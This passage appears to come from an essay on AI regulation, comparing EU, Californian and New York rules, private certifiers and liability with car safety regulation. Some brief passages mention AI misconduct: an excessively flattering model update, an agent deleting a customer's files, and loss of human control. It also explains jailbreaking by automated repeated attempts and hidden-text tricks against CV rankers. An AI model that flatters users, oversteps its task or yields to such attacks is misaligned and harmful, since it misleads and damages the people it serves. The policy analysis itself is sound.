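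The maker normally chooses the notified body, which creates the conflict of interest that Duflo's experiment in Gujarat measured. The maker must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, so it cannot apply to several at once and keep the most favourable decision. But it can still apply first to the body it expects to be easiest.

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly removes this choice by making the Commission responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The maker applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take the work away if the body performs badly. The maker still pays the body directly.

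The same amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU gave the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as its reasons. The Sixth Circuit found a similar problem with the crash-test dummy in 1972, when makers had a duty to comply before anyone had defined how to measure compliance.

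Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other side because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. Some delay was hard to avoid without standards, but it will achieve little if the standards are late again.

### One system through the procedure

Suppose that a software company sells a program that ranks job applications. Under the amended Act, the company would go through the following steps.

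1. It works out whether the program is high-risk. Hiring is on the list. The Act excuses systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as this program does.
2. It sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, handling data and correcting faults.
3. It meets the requirements for the program itself. It must look for risks, check the training data for bias, keep automatic logs, write instructions for employers and let a person overrule the ranking. It may use sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and if other data would not do.
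4. It writes technical documentation showing how the program meets these requirements.
5. It assesses itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires three checks: that the quality management system complies with the Act, that the documentation shows that the program does, and that the company's actual development and monitoring match the documentation.
6. It signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the program or its documents, and registers the program in an EU database.
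7. After the sale it monitors how the program performs and reports serious incidents. If it substantially modifies the program, it must repeat the assessment.

In the sixth step the company certifies itself, much as American carmakers do, but against far less definite requirements. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified men and 10 percent of qualified women. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the company would have to test the program on about 3,200 qualified applicants of each sex. If it used 200 of each, it would probably find no significant difference and could sign the declaration in good faith. A good standard would specify the sample size and the largest acceptable gap, which is one reason the lack of standards matters so much.

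If a program keeps learning after the sale, the company can describe the expected changes in its first assessment, and those changes then don't require a new one. Makers of medical devices in the United States have a similar option. For changes that are harder to classify, the company makes the first judgement, as carmakers do under UN Regulation 156.

The company could also avoid the procedure for some time by selling the program early. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 needs no assessment until its design changes significantly, and one copy lawfully sold before that date exempts later copies of the same model. This rule spares companies from certifying all their old products at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old design unchanged or to describe a large change as a small one. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

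If the company built the ranking program on another firm's general-purpose model, a national authority supervises it, but if it developed both, the Commission's AI Office does. The amendment lets the AI Office inspect company premises, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. Nobody outside the company has to look at a self-assessment until someone uses these powers.

### Why cars are treated separately

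Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to driverless cars, although they are plainly a high-risk use of AI. The Act divides regulated products into two lists. Makers of products on the first list, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, must meet the Act's requirements as part of their usual product approval. *Annex I* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) puts the EU's two main vehicle regulations on the second list, together with those for trains and ships. For these products, the EU writes AI requirements into the sector's own rules.

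The AI Act is only loosely linked to vehicle rules. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's edition of the Act, quotes the provision on airport security equipment, under which officials writing technical rules must ensure that the Act's requirements are "taken into account". The provisions on cars use similar language, so the Commission could depart from the Act in a vehicle rule if it had considered the Act and found a reason to.

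The separation makes sense for cars because vehicle authorities already audit manufacturers' safety management and test automated vehicles on tracks and roads, so a second certificate would mostly repeat that work. The Omnibus moved industrial machinery to the same list and requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It also lets member states allow road tests of AI in vehicles under a plan agreed with the authorities.

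### General-purpose models

The AI Act deals with general-purpose models separately because nobody can list everything people will use them for. Developers of all such models must document them. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this group.

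A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the developer decides in advance what level it will accept, tests the model against that level and sends the AI Office a report before release. Outside evaluators should normally test the model too, but a developer can do without them if it cannot find anyone qualified or if the model resembles one already shown to be safe. If a serious incident involves a death, the developer has ten days to report it.

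Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. The legal duties apply either way, but signatories can use the code to show how they meet them. The code does not amount to certification, because the developer sets the acceptable level of risk and nobody issues a statement that the model meets an outside requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

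California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

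SB 53 does somewhat more than require disclosure. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague one is easier to comply with than a strict one. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

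After amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped that ban, which would have required New York to judge the model as well as the paperwork.

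The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, requires the least. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's.

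### Regulatory markets

A government that wants outside checks on AI needs people who can do them, but AI companies pay such people far more than governments usually can. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, therefore propose licensed private regulators. When they wrote the paper, Hadfield worked at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark worked at Anthropic.

In their plan, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry must then hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch. A private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke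 the licence of a regulator whose clients do too much harm.

Letting elected governments choose the goals answers the complaint that industry bodies make political decisions when they write technical standards. Competition is meant to encourage investment in better methods of supervision. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would develop such methods.

One objection is that companies will hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases in which private checking failed badly. Credit-rating agencies misjudged the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis while facing neither official oversight nor liability for their errors, and the FAA supervised Boeing inadequately before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them must achieve the outcome the government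 sets to keep their licences. The government would also watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report each other's cheating.

That reply works where the government can measure the outcome. The government could compare the injury rates of two robotaxi fleets under different regulators within months. For rare disasters, the results arrive too late. Suppose strict supervision leaves a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and lenient supervision 2 percent. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 95 percent under the strict regulator and 90 percent under the lenient one. The government would probably see no difference, while companies would notice straight away that the lenient regulator costs them less.

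Hadfield and Clark also concede that the market might be too small to support several competing regulators if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. This is a serious problem for the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. It matters less in hiring or banking, where many firms use AI.

### Protection from liability

Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025. A state would license private bodies independent of the industry. Each would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. The state would shield a certified developer from all tort liability there, so people harmed by its AI could not sue it for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

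Ball argues that courts are bad at deciding technical questions on which even experts disagree. He also thinks the threat of lawsuits can discourage candour. If a developer discovers an unlikely but terrible danger that would be expensive to prevent, it may keep quiet so it can later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

He expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier, so he proposes making that choice risky. If the state finds a certifier negligent, it revokes the certifier's licence, and every developer the certifier covered loses its protection. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But if most of the industry used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose dozens of companies to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so a state might hesitate.

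Full protection is also a bigger concession than carmakers get. An American carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be sued, which gives it a reason to deal with dangers the standards don't cover. Under Ball's plan, a certified developer that was merely careless would owe its victims nothing. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the proposal and suggested that certification should reduce liability without removing it. That seems better, because AI standards are new and bound to leave gaps.

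Legislatures have been cautious about licensing private certifiers for AI. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license them. As first written, it gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that year, while SB 53, which has neither licensed certifiers nor protection from liability, became law. Europe's notified bodies come closer to licensed private certifiers, but they check compliance with requirements set by law and official standards rather than competing to write their own. Passing an outside assessment also does not protect the maker from lawsuits.

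Frazier's proposal in The Regulatory Review is for an institute that, without licensing anything, would test new technologies and publish the results, as IIHS does for cars, so that buyers demand safer products. This works best when the buyer is the person at risk, which gives someone choosing a family car a strong reason to care about its crash rating. Someone choosing a chatbot gains almost nothing from knowing that it would refuse to help a stranger build a weapon.

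### What carries over from cars

Like carmakers, AI developers know far more about their products than regulators do. Cruise was able to leave out of its report to NHTSA that its car had dragged a pedestrian, because Cruise held the recordings. An AI developer holds the training data, the internal test results and the records of how people use the model. Penalties for false reports and whistleblower protections are therefore as useful for AI as for cars, and SB 53 has both.

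Makers in both industries also fit their products to tests. Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested, and an AI developer can train a model on questions that resemble a public benchmark.

Rules that name a particular technology also become outdated. The AI laws mostly avoid naming techniques, but several use the amount of computing in training to decide which models to cover. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.6 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. To address this, SB 53 has a state agency recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, a process the American mirror standard never had.

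The European Commission can similarly change a list in the Omnibus without a new law. The list sorts AI into technical categories, such as systems that process images or generate text, to show which kinds each notified body is competent to assess. It puts AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, under "emerging" technologies, a label that may soon look odd.

### What does not carry over

A robotaxi is designed to drive only under specified conditions, called its operational design domain. Its operator can keep it off freeways and out of floods, and a certifier can list the roads and weather to test. A general-purpose model has no such limits and may write a poem, diagnose a rash and operate somebody's computer within an hour. A developer can block some subjects, but users keep finding uses that the developer never tested.

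The AI Act partly avoids this difficulty by certifying a system for a stated purpose. The CV-sorting program handles only job applications, so its maker can say what it should do and test it on realistic examples. The difficulty returns when somebody adapts a general model for a sensitive use. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) changes the numbers inside a model and makes earlier proofs and checks of its safety obsolete. A certificate for the general model would therefore not cover the adapted version.

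Under the amended Act, the company that adapts a general AI system for a high-risk use becomes responsible for the new assessment. The original maker must supply documents, known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Cautious makers may well do so routinely, which would leave the adapter to assess a system it knows much less about. This problem is rare with cars because customers seldom rewrite the braking software.

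Miles driven are also a fairly good measure of a car's exposure to risk, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps to complete a task and makes one harmful mistake in every 500 tasks. The rate is one in 500 per task but one in 500,000 per step, and either figure could appear in a company's report. Counting conversations is no better, because correcting a comma and advising someone with chest pain would each count as one. Human drivers also provide a benchmark for cars, whereas nobody records how often people give their friends bad medical advice. Narrow uses are again easier to measure. The natural unit for the CV-sorting program is one application, and an employer can compare its rankings with those of human recruiters.

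Deliberate misuse makes an even bigger difference. Very few road users try to make a robotaxi crash, so an average over ordinary driving is informative. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime will look for a wording that works. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of such attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. With a program to generate the attempts, that might take an afternoon, and the person can then share the successful wording with others. A certifier therefore has to test how well a model resists skilled attackers, and the result holds only until somebody finds a better attack.

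Recalls also work differently for AI models than for cars. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can correct it much faster than a carmaker can fix a car, by withdrawing the bad version for every user at once, as OpenAI did with its excessively flattering update. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. A recall also cannot undo some of the harms people fear most. If a model has helped someone make a dangerous virus, correcting the model does not stop the virus from spreading. A faulty car can do irreversible harm too, but the deaths happen in separate crashes over time, and regulators can usually step in before there are many.

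These differences are large for general-purpose models and much smaller for AI in a defined job. The CV-sorting program has a stated purpose, a unit of exposure and people doing the same job to compare it with. Some applicants will try to trick it with hidden text, but the damage is limited and an employer can reconsider a candidate.

### Permits or lawsuits

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who joined NHTSA as senior safety adviser in late 2021, thinks the experience with self-driving cars should make governments stricter about AI in general. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she argues that automation only moves human error from the driver to the programmer, where it is harder to find.

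She also warns that AI fails in ways nobody expects. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. AI systems also need constant maintenance because the world changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus after its software predicted where the rear would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements. A sensible precaution in one car can also cause trouble across a city. About 20 Cruise cars once lost contact with their control centre, stopped together and trapped another driver.

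Cummings wants agencies to define the conditions in which an AI system may operate, issue permits for those conditions and hire people who understand the technology. She does not want a ban or a pause. Some of her evidence is out of date. She reported that self-driving cars were in rear-end collisions about twice as often as human drivers, which does not fit Waymo's later record, and she doubted that AI could cope with uncertainty at all. Her points about unexpected failures and maintenance have held up better, as Waymo's trouble with school buses and construction zones shows. Permits limited to certain conditions suit robotaxis and hiring software. For a general-purpose model, an agency would first have to find conditions it could enforce, such as limits on who may use the model or which tools the model may control.

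The alternative is to let companies release products, make them pay for the harm they cause and correct the rules afterwards. Frazier notes that American regulators have already moved towards acting case by case after the event, partly because agencies find this easier. This approach also suits a technology that changes quickly, because regulators do not have to predict every danger. Developers that expect to pay for harm have a reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover. Useful products also reach people sooner, which can save lives.

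In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when liability works better than regulation. It has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, which is true of AI. It works badly when the people harmed are unlikely to sue, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. A job applicant whom a program unfairly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. And if a company has assets *W* and causes harm *H* with probability *p*, it can expect to pay at most

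*p* × min(*H*, *W*).

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could prevent it by spending $200 million. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society but saves the developer only $100 million in expected payments, so a developer considering only money would not take it. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

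Liability is therefore a reasonable main safeguard against harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for a company to pay for, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. It is much weaker against disasters, where governments need to see evidence before a system is released. Disclosure laws can also make lawsuits more effective. Once a developer has published its precautions, as SB 53 requires, an injured person's lawyer can compare them with what the developer did.
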